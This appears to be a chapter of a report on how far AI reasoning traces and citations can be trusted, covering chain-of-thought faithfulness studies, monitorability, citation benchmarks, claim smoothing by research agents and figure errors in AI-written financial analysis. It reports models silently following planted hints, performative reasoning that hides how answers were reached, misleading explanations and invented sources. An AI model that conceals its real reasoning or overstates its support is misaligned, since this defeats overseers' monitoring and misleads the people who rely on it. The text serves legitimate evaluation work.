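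### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Truncation shows what a model would answer if it were stopped partway through its reasoning. A probe is a small program trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity, without interrupting it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, it used a third model to check whether the reasoning written so far had settled on an answer.

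On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe and reader improved at almost the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where zero means that the text keeps pace with the internal activity. GPT-OSS-120B showed a weaker contrast, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

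In 215 of 522 responses to the easy questions, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. One of these responses concerned the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, which suggests pretence, though the evidence doesn't require that interpretation. A doctor who recognizes a rash at a glance may still run through the alternatives, which is good practice even when it doesn't change the diagnosis. Her notes would then record her checks but leave out how she reached the diagnosis. An auditor who reads a performative chain of thought likewise sees checks rather than how the model reached its answer, but doesn't know this.

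Some of the written reasoning was informative. Changes of course, such as a reconsideration or a sudden realization, were about half as frequent in the confident responses as in the others, so they probably reflect real uncertainty. If the pattern from exam questions holds in the clinic, the reasoning will be least informative about the questions that doctors ask most routinely, such as a standard dose, because answering them is closer to recall than to multi-step science.

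### Incomplete but still useful

Some researchers think these results have led people to dismiss written reasoning too quickly. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so text that omits a hint may only be incomplete. They took cases where small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced all the written reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, even though it omitted the hint.

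They also sampled many responses to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, one Google model came close to 90%. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with the less conspicuous hints. The surgeon reads only one response, so even the 90% overstates how often the surgeon would see the hint mentioned. If every question had the same chance of producing a mention, a model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of its attempts would reach about 89% over 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89.

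A better argument for reading explanations is that they help people predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, from very small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might read a patient's profile, predict heart disease and explain why. Five other models then had to guess its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score was

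gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, a gain of 33% (0.10/0.30). Across 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and were highest for diabetes and lowest for moral dilemmas. The experiment mainly tested the explanations that models give users, but Mayne and colleagues report the same conclusion for reasoning traces.

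Most of these gains came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, rather than from the model's access to its own workings. When the team substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. A doctor who had read the first explanation would have expected it to continue straight again, and nothing in the explanation showed that it was misleading.

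### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning can be useful to a reader even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning wrongly states that the patient's kidneys are normal, the surgeon can spot the error at once, whether or not that sentence affected the dose. Monitorability is the degree to which a given reader can detect a given behaviour from the text, whereas faithfulness is how accurately the text reflects the model's computation. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chain of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody treats it as a sufficient explanation.

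Some behaviours are easier to detect because the model can't carry them out without writing them down. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared simple hints, which state an answer, with hints that the model has to compute, for example by modular arithmetic. They tested 11 models on exam questions that each model could normally answer. All 11 followed simple hints more often than chance, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 did this the most, choosing the hinted option without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint. When the hint required computation, the rate at which models followed it without mentioning it fell to about the chance level for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always mentioned them.

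The experiment can't show whether a model that ignored a difficult hint couldn't work it out or was less inclined to use it. If the pattern holds more widely, though, a long dose calculation from age, weight and creatinine would tend to appear in the model's written reasoning, where a doctor could check it. The reasoning could easily omit that the model deferred to a colleague's suggestion, because deferring requires no calculation.

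Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that evidence that written reasoning is faithful doesn't establish that it can be monitored, or vice versa. In their first case study, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights looked for security flaws in computer code. Changing its internal activity along a direction linked to the stated reasoning altered some of its verdicts, which is some evidence that the text reflected the computation. Yet a panel of three OpenAI models judged the quality of its analyses badly, even when given the correct answers. The panel matched the human verdict in 42% of 59 cases, while approving every analysis would have matched it in 53%. In one case, all three models accepted a fluent account of a flaw that could not exist.

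The other case study had the opposite result. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether a professor hint had changed the answer, but seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed. The monitor did not need the reasoning, since comparing each final answer with the correct one gives the same result. A vendor who reports that a monitor sorted 22 out of 22 cases correctly has therefore not shown that the reasoning is faithful.

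### What reaches the user

Young could read the full reasoning because he used open-weight models, but customers of the largest closed models usually can't. OpenAI shows at most a summary, and the interface through which app companies use Claude also returns a summary instead of the full text, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). This complicates the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, because a summary could leave out a mention of the hint even if the full reasoning included one.

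Li and colleagues argue that summarizing may remove hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but if they are right, a summary loses the passages that Boppana and colleagues found most likely to reflect real uncertainty. The surgeon would read a coherent argument for the dose and not learn that the model had changed course twice.

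The company behind her app decides whether she sees even the summary. If it shows her only the answer, she sees the kind of text that usually omitted the hint in Young's runs.

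## Measurements of search-based systems: whether cited sources support the text

Even when an app hides the model's reasoning, it usually shows its citations, and the surgeon can open them. Researchers can check them too, because checking requires only the answer and the cited page.

Her question about one dose may need only one search, but a report on blood thinners after hip surgery in patients with failing kidneys is a task for a research agent, which plans its own searches, reads the results and writes a long text with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one under the name "Deep Research".

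### From the question to the cited report

Research agents go through roughly the same steps, and a different error can enter at each.

| Step | What the system does | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Splits the question into smaller ones | The kidney condition drops out |
| Search | Looks for pages on each | The best trial is missing, or the page has gone offline |
| Select passages | Cuts extracts from the pages | The extract omits that the trial excluded kidney patients |
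| Summarise | Condenses extracts into notes | "Fewer clots in patients under 75" becomes "fewer clots" |
| Write | Combines notes into claims | A claim goes further than any of the notes |
| Attach citations | Links claims to addresses | The address is invented, or the page is real but doesn't support the claim |

An early error can make the report wrong even if every later step is done correctly. For example, if the plan leaves out the kidney condition, the report will answer the wrong question. Some systems write a claim and its citation together, while others write the claim first and then look for a page that supports it, but the surgeon sees the same link in both cases.

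### Precision and recall

Two fractions describe how well a report's citations hold up:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations support / claims that need a citation

Suppose the surgeon's report makes ten factual claims. Seven have one citation each and three have none. She opens all seven pages and finds that six support their claims, while the seventh describes a real trial of a different dose. Precision is 6/7, or 86%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

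A system can have high precision by citing very little. If the report had cited only its safest claim, its precision would have been 100% and its recall 10%. A well-written report can also have low recall. *DREAM* (2026) tested two open research agents that scored close to zero on citations, mainly because they rarely tied a claim to a particular source, though such agents can write informative reports.

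Both fractions count every claim equally, so in an answer about a drug, neither shows whether the unsupported claim is the dose or a remark about the drug's history. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months", the only fact requested.

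### Addresses that never existed

A citation can't support the text if its web address doesn't lead to a page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in response to 100 research questions. When a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed; otherwise, they counted the address as invented.

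Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses failed to load, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. The paper's summary gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of invented addresses, 13.3% of 11,309. It cited about 113 addresses per report, so a typical report contained around 15 that had probably never existed. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once worked. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, none of the dead links had archived copies, which suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of copying them from search results. However, each of the four cited only 296 to 402 addresses.

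Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because they did not count a page as dead if it blocked automated visitors. But some of the figures could be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

Chatbots without search used to do far worse. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's scholarly references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. A service can avoid this problem by citing only from its own collection, which is consistent with Lotan and colleagues finding no fabricated citations in OpenEvidence's answers.

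Rao and colleagues also gave three newer models questions from 32 fields and collected 168,021 web addresses. The share that failed to load ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine, the share was 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This error is easy to fix. The team wrote an 83-line checking program and let the models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A much smaller model ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. However, a working link shows only that the page exists. If a model replaces a dead address with a live one after writing the claim, the report looks better even though the claim may have no more support than before.

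### Whether the page supports the claim

The 100 questions came from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published the previous June that researchers still use. Half are in English and half in Chinese, and they cover 22 fields. To check whether sources support the text, a language model splits each report into statements paired with the web addresses they cite. A program downloads each page, and the model labels the statement as supported or unsupported by it. The share of statements labelled as supported, which the paper calls citation accuracy, measures precision.

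OpenAI's research agent scored 78%, Gemini's 81%, Grok's 84% and Perplexity's 90%. Rao and colleagues summarize the benchmark's results as 78% to 94%, but that range leaves out several search models, including one from Perplexity that scored 39%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94%, but it averaged fewer than ten supported citations per report, compared with 111 for Gemini's agent. At 81% accuracy, Gemini's agent would also have averaged about 25 unsupported citations per report. All these systems date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

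How a benchmark treats dead links can change its citation-support scores considerably. Suppose 13 of a report's 100 citations are dead links, and 81% of the other 87 support their claims. Then about 70 of the 100 citations support their claims, but a benchmark that skips pages it can't load would report 81%. Rao and colleagues argue that these scores overestimate reliability when systems invent some of the URLs they cite.

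*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity published in February, gives a best citation score of 64.6%, which measures something else. Its 100 tasks are based on requests that Perplexity users had made. Experts drew up a checklist for each task with help from a language model. The checklists average 39 items, about five of them on citations. Each item has a weight, which is negative if the item describes a fault:

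score = total weight of the items that apply / total of the positive weights

The 64.6% is therefore a weighted share of what the experts wanted from the citations, such as a link to a particular primary document. It is not the share of citations that support their claims. The same system scored 75.1% when every item counted equally. It did much better on presentation (90.3%) than on factual accuracy (67.9%), so a reader who judged its reports by their presentation would overrate them.

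The choice of judge matters even more. Gemini 3 Pro gave the top system an overall score of 70.5%, GPT-5.2 gave it 50.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 75.5%, though all three ranked it first. This ranking calls for caution because the system was Perplexity's own, although the designers also sent a checklist back for revision whenever Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons across such benchmarks must account for differences in settings, model versions and metrics. A hospital that saw a score of 90% for Perplexity's agent in 2025 and 65% in 2026 could not conclude that the agent's citations had become worse.

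### Claims that lose their qualifications

Suppose a trial finds that a reduced dose prevented clots in patients with mild kidney disease, and the report cites it for the claim that a reduced dose works in kidney disease. A checker who has to answer yes or no might well accept the citation, even though the trial doesn't show that the dose would work for the surgeon's patient, who has severe kidney disease.

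Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call it smoothing when a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. Their October study scored 5,674 conclusions from seven systems on questions from four benchmarks. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence supporting it, and another searched for evidence limiting or contradicting it. A model then grouped the evidence by topic, and a judge model scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The team counted scores of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe.

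These are the results on the largest benchmark, which had 65 questions:

| System | Conclusions | Material or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with search | 430 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with search | 443 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 445 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 404 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 435 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 408 | 61% | 7% |
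| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93% | 35% |

Smoothing took three recurring forms. Some conclusions combined findings that nobody had tested together, such as a report's claim that three ways of speeding up a model would work in combination. Others extended a result beyond the conditions of the original experiment. The rest used language that sounded final, such as a statement that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem when, according to the cited papers, it only reduces it.

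One reason is that the systems opened few of the documents they cited. GPT Luna opened 95 of 496 (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned. For Luna, this was typically an extract of about 585 characters, which is shorter than many abstracts. A rule that excludes patients with kidney failure usually appears in a trial's methods section, so such an extract may not include it.

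Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the two models the full text of the documents they had cited. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell only from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet. Telling the models to match each claim to its evidence, without giving them the full documents, lowered the shares to 26% and 44%. Doing both lowered them to 12% and 25%. The models therefore needed the evidence as well as an explicit instruction not to go beyond it.

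The scores depend on a judge model, and smoothing is partly a matter of opinion. Two people who scored the same 73 conclusions gave identical scores 58% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. One of them agreed with the judge on 62% of the conclusions it marked 3 or higher. A score for a single claim is therefore weak evidence against it, and the percentages in the table could be off substantially. Scoring errors would be a less likely explanation for the gap between 27% and 93%, since the same judge scored every system.

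### Which agent made the mistake

Many research agents consist of several models. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. When a claim in the report is wrong, any of them could have introduced the error.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published a method in August for finding out. It judges each agent only against the material that the agent received, and assumes for the moment that this material was correct. For each sentence the agent wrote, a judge model goes through these steps:

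1. Find the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the agent hallucinated.
2. Set aside passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Look for citations on the sentence. If there are none, the agent left its output uncited.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If they no longer support it, the citations are insufficient.

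If the sentence passes, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test until it finds a fault or reaches an original web page. Suppose the surgeon's report contains the words "halve the dose" and a citation to a trial. The orchestrator took both from a researcher's note, so the orchestrator passes the test. The researcher had received only an extract from the trial, and the extract doesn't mention halving the dose, so the method attributes the error to the researcher.

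The team tested three open systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 70.8% of the sampled sentences from the researcher agents contained a mistake, compared with 30.9% of those from the orchestrator. Yet the method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. Many of the researcher agents' mistakes never reached the report, and most of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations.

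The rule for assigning blame also contributes to that figure, because the search starts at the final report and stops at the first fault it finds. It therefore misses a fault when two lie behind one error, the problem described earlier. If a researcher invents a dose and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator is blamed, and repairing the citation would leave the invented dose in place.

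In the two systems with stronger models, agents that condensed one document at a time had low error rates, between 0.9% and 6.4%. But AI-Q's searchers also summarized all the documents that a search returned, and 62% of the sampled sentences in these summaries contained a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 tasks, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. With standard errors of about four points, the gains in recall are less certain than the gain in precision.

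When people classified 50 sentences by hand, the automated classification matched theirs on 38. The method also needs a full log of what every agent received, so a hospital that buys a closed system could not run it, though the developer could.

### A record for every claim

A system's log lists the searches it ran and the pages it opened, but not which passage was meant to support which sentence. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (February 2026) proposed that research agents should record this as they write. Their aim is claim-level auditability, which they define as an independent reviewer's ability to verify a claim with far less effort than it took to produce.

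Their proposed record is a network with three kinds of entry. A source entry stores an address, the relevant excerpt and the time of retrieval. A reasoning entry stores an inference, its type and the model that made it. A claim entry stores the statement and its place in the report. Links between entries are labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "is a prerequisite for", and each "supports" link also has a strength between 0 and 1. In the surgeon's case, a "supports" link would run from the trial's excerpt to the recommended dose. A "contradicts" link, which an ordinary citation list has no place for, would run to the same dose from a trial with the opposite result.

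Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of such a record:

- Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- Soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim, which makes it a form of citation precision.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

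In an invented example, an agent reads four papers and draws three conclusions. Only one conclusion has a complete path (coverage 1/3), one citation in four supports its claim (soundness 1/4), and the agent reports neither of two conflicts (transparency 0/2).

The record requires computing time and storage, and it delays the report because the system would check claims during writing and hold back those that fail. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automated checks of the network take milliseconds per claim, and that an unreliable report creates more work later. They cite an AI-written paper that claimed improved training efficiency although its method had used 23% more computation. Evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to catch this.

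These replies are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the overhead or test how quickly an expert can work with the record. Following a stored link may take milliseconds, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim requires another model, which can be wrong. If the model writes the reasoning entries itself, they may be no more faithful than a chain of thought. The links between claims and excerpts avoid this problem because the surgeon can compare the two texts herself.

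Developers often don't publish even the simpler kind of record, the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released seeds or traces.

### What a supporting citation leaves open

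A citation can support an answer that the model took from its weights rather than from the cited source, as in the earlier example of the old and current guidelines. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some systems are designed to work this way, looking for sources only after writing the answer.

To test for it, they used Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere had trained to cite documents. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it without context at the end of another document, and asked the question again. A model that relied on the content of its sources should have ignored the addition. In cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when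 the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's summary overstates the result by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure comes from the least favourable of three conditions, in which the researchers had planted the text, and is not the rate among ordinary citations. The experiment also covered only one model, now two years old. It shows that a model can cite by matching words, but not how often current systems do so.

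As a more direct test, a developer could edit the retrieved guideline to say 20 mg instead of 40 mg and run the question again. If the answer changes to 20 mg, the model used the guideline. If it stays at 40 mg, the guideline was not necessary for the answer, and a second document or the model's weights may have supplied the same number.

The source may also be wrong. Precision and recall measure agreement between the report and the cited page, so a false claim copied from the page, such as a wrong dose in a forum post, counts as correctly cited. In the test by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to the discussion site Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models. *DRACO* partly addresses this problem by rewarding citations to primary documents.

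Scientific papers aren't always reliable either. Rasheed and colleagues note that by 2024 the publisher Wiley had retracted more than 11,300 papers after investigating fraud at its Hindawi journals. The surgeon would recognize a forum post at once, but she couldn't tell a fraudulent trial from any other without checking whether the journal has retracted it.

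## Case studies: checking the figures in AI-written financial analysis

A financial analyst has an advantage over the surgeon because listed American companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the analyst can compare most figures in a report with those filings. But a figure can match the filing exactly and still be wrong for the sentence that uses it, since the digits alone don't show what they measure.

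### What an analyst has to defend

A client or manager may ask an analyst to justify any number in a report. If she copied it from a filing, she must be able to name the filing, the period, the unit and exactly what the company was counting. If she calculated it, she must also be able to give the formula and her assumptions, such as whether she left out a one-off gain.

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) turns much of this into a five-point test. A number must match its sentence on entity (whose money or shares), concept (which kind of amount), period, unit and scope (the whole group or one part of it).

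### An operating margin from filing to report

The operating margin is the share of revenue that remains after a company has paid the costs of running its business, but before interest and tax:

operating margin = operating income / revenue

An invented company has revenue of $8,000 million and operating income of $960 million, so its operating margin is 12.0%. To report that margin, an AI agent has to choose the formula, collect the inputs, do the division and write up the answer. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026), a benchmark for such calculations, grades these four stages separately. The table shows what the agent would report after some mistakes that are easy to make.

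| What the agent used | Calculation ($ millions) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The correct inputs | 960 / 8,000 | 12.0% |
| Last year's filing | 836 / 7,600 | 11.0% |
| The fourth quarter only | 290 / 2,150 | 13.5% |
| "Adjusted" income, which leaves out restructuring costs | 1,040 / 8,000 | 13.0% |
| The largest division only | 700 / 5,000 | 14.0% |

Each of these margins is believable, with correct arithmetic and inputs from real filings. If the agent also misread the units of both inputs, taking millions of dollars for thousands, the margin would still be 12.0%, but the dollar amounts elsewhere in the report would be a thousand times too small.

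The correct margin can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the $960 million includes an $80 million gain from selling a warehouse. Without it, the margin is 880 / 8,000 = 11.0%, the same as last year. Attributing the rise from 11.0% to 12.0% to greater efficiency would be a mistake, even though both figures are right.

### Claims that the cited page does not support

General citation benchmarks rarely include financial analysis. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), an April paper from a team at JPMorganChase, compares AI-written share research with reports by professional analysts. The team collected 100 analyst reports from two firms, covering 25 large American companies over two quarters. Research agents from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI (the maker of Grok) then wrote about the same companies in the firms' formats, and were told to use only information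 available at the time. The benchmark scores the quality of the analysis, the accuracy of the forecasts, and whether the cited pages support the claims. It uses language models to check that support, much as DeepResearch Bench does.

Haque and colleagues write that 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations, but their detailed results are worse. The share of claims without support ranged from 14% for OpenAI's agent to 59% for Grok, and also varied with which firm's format the report followed. Only OpenAI's two results and one of Perplexity's were between 10% and 20%. All four agents ran on 2025 models, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

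A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. One report correctly stated that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares, but cited a page that didn't mention them. In one format, 55% of the claims by Google's agent lacked support, mostly because the links were too generic, kept changing or would not open.

Other claims were wrong. One report stated that Britain's competition authority had accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024, and cited the authority's own page on the case. The timetable on that page lists the closure as 3 November. The company, the outcome and the source were correct, so an analyst who skimmed the page might well have accepted the claim. If she used it to explain a movement in Amazon's share price that February, her explanation would be wrong too.

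Readers can spot some errors without opening any source. One AI report used operating margins of 32% to 34% in its valuation, while its forecast table had 35.1% and 35.3% for the last two years. Another used revenue growth of 8% a year, although its table implied about 10%. Haque and colleagues guess that the agents research each section separately and never reconcile the sections.

The team also checked the human reports, which often have no citations. A model with web search confirmed 76% of one firm's claims and classed about 5% as errors, some of which were due to rounding or conflicting sources. The 76% isn't comparable with the agents' scores because this model could look anywhere for support.

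### The right number from the wrong account

When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The group held 2,854,645. The number 256 does appear in a genuine filing, but as the holding of one firm within the group. An analyst who searched the filing for "256" would have found it and might have stopped checking.

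Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". Their October 2026 benchmark has 540 questions on 2,163 SEC documents, and it judges the digits and arithmetic separately from the five points of meaning. These are the results for three current models, as percentages of the figures that the program could score:

| Model | Digits and arithmetic right | Right number, wrong account: all questions | Company accounts | Investors' shareholdings |
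|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% | 5.4% | 34.3% |

Current models rarely miscopy a number, and the two stronger ones seldom misread ordinary company accounts. Shareholdings are harder to interpret because the meaning of a row depends on rules that may not appear beside it. For example, investors reported values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in dollars after that. When a question asked for a group's combined holding, fewer than half of each model's figures had the right meaning, though these questions covered only nine groups.

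A shareholding about 11,000 times too small is easy to spot once someone looks, but an error in ExxonMobil's debt is harder to notice. When asked how much of that debt was due within a year, GPT-6 Astra gave $4.89 billion, from a row that covers only long-term debt. The correct total was $4.96 billion, which includes $63 million of bank loans. Across the three models, another 37 figures matched the correct answer but came from the wrong place, usually the wrong year.

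The checking program made mistakes as well. At first it passed only 70.8% of Claude's figures on meaning, but after the team fixed bugs in the program, it passed 93.8% for the same answers. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 figures from the three models and judged that about a fifth of the figures it had failed on meaning should have passed, while about 5% of its passes were wrong. A bank that buys an automated checker would therefore have to audit it too.

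The setup probably made the models look somewhat worse than they would in practice. They could run only six searches per question, each returning five passages, and in a separate test such searches found all the necessary evidence for 57% of questions.

### One agent, seven identical runs

Galeone, Park and colleagues studied a single agent in more depth in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (November 2026). The agent comes with a public finance benchmark and runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. They ran it seven times on the same 18 questions without changing anything. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria in each run. Between 15 and 28 criteria switched from pass to fail or back from one run to the next.

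In six of the seven runs, the agent opened an Amazon filing for the wrong fiscal period. It made the same mistake with three other companies, but only in some runs. An analyst who tested the agent once on one of those three could have concluded that it handles periods correctly.

The team then ran nine other questions three times each and classified the 20 failures by who would have to fix them. It assigned 13 to whoever writes the agent's instructions, four to the model and three to its tools. It assigned none to the data, because the classification counts opening an old filing as a fault in the instructions if the new one was available. The logs were good evidence of what had gone wrong. Four language models that saw them without the diagnosis agreed with it on this point in 75 of 80 comparisons. Responsibility depended on how it was defined, and when asked which part was responsible, the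 four models blamed the agent's model in 66 of 80 answers.

Even the fault could be hard to recognize. One question about ASP Isotopes used years ending in February, although the company reports by calendar year. The question concerned another company that ASP Isotopes had agreed to buy, but the diagnostic software, one of the four models and, for a while, the researchers treated the question as faulty. In one run, the agent's search had returned the right document, but the agent did not use it.

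Finally, software used the diagnoses to revise the agent. Its accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on the 18 development questions, but by only 1.5 points on the nine test questions, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +7.2. A separate set of changes cut costs to about a third, and that saving persisted on the test questions. The study had no control group, such as an agent revised without the diagnoses, so the saving can't be attributed to the diagnoses. With one agent and nine test questions, the study is also weak evidence about how often other agents fail. The readers who checked the diagnoses were language models, so it is unclear whether a human analyst could do the same from the logs.

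### A grid of claims and a map of filings

Two designs from 2026 try to make such checks easier. *EVIDENCELENS* (Gu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that splits an answer into single claims and lists them as the rows of a grid, called the claim-evidence matrix. The columns are pieces of evidence, grouped into text, tables and charts. Each cell marks whether the evidence supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or is only background.

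Their main example resembles the warehouse sale. An answer attributes a higher operating margin to efficiency and adds that one-off items didn't matter. In a chat window, the claims about the higher margin and the one-off items would have looked equally sound. Here, the row for the higher margin shows support from a table and a chart, while the row for one-off items shows contradictions from a footnote on an asset sale, a jump in other operating income and a third-quarter spike.

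The prototype also suggests which claims to check first:

priority = 0.5 × (model's confidence − support) + 0.3 if any evidence contradicts the claim + 0.1 if all the evidence is of one kind + 0.1 if the claim is a weakly supported explanation

The first term counts as zero if support exceeds confidence. In an invented example, a contradicted claim with confidence 0.9 and support 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5. An uncontradicted claim with the same confidence and support of 0.8, from both a table and a chart, scores 0.05. This is a sensible order for an analyst with little time, provided that the program has matched claims and evidence correctly. But Gu and colleagues say that the grid needs extra grouping beyond about 20 claims, and a full report can easily have 60.

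The other design, from *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026), changes how the system searches. It uses an ontology, a formal map of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. The system links every passage to a page, that page to a filing, and that filing to a company, and it records which links it followed and which it rejected. Asked for Amazon's 2019 net income, an ordinary keyword search ranked a Nike filing first. Lunyakin's system prevents this error by blocking passages about other companies, but its second and third results came from Amazon's 2017 accounts.

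The same pattern held over 145 questions. None of the 426 passages the system retrieved concerned the wrong company, compared with 16.8% for keyword search. But when a question named a period, 20.5% of the system's passages came from a different one, only slightly better than the 23.0% for keyword search. The system's citations matched the correct sources somewhat better (0.515 against 0.463 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it did not give more correct answers (11.0% against 11.7%). Both percentages were low partly because the test used a small model and strict automatic grading. An analyst could trace an answer all the way to its source and still end up with a margin from the wrong year.

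No practising analysts tested either design. Gu and colleagues outline a user study and Lunyakin plans one, but nobody has yet measured whether the grid or the map saves analysts time or helps them catch more errors.

### What a spot check can find

For now, then, the analyst mostly has to check by hand. Say a report has 60 figures, of which 9 are wrong. That is 15%, about the rate at which DeepSeek's figures came from the wrong account. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking everything takes five hours, so she picks ten figures at random. The chance that all ten are right is

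(51/60) × (50/59) × … × (42/51) ≈ 0.17

She therefore has about an 83% chance of finding at least one error. But on average she finds only 10 × 9/60 = 1.5 errors, which leaves 7.5 wrong figures in the report.

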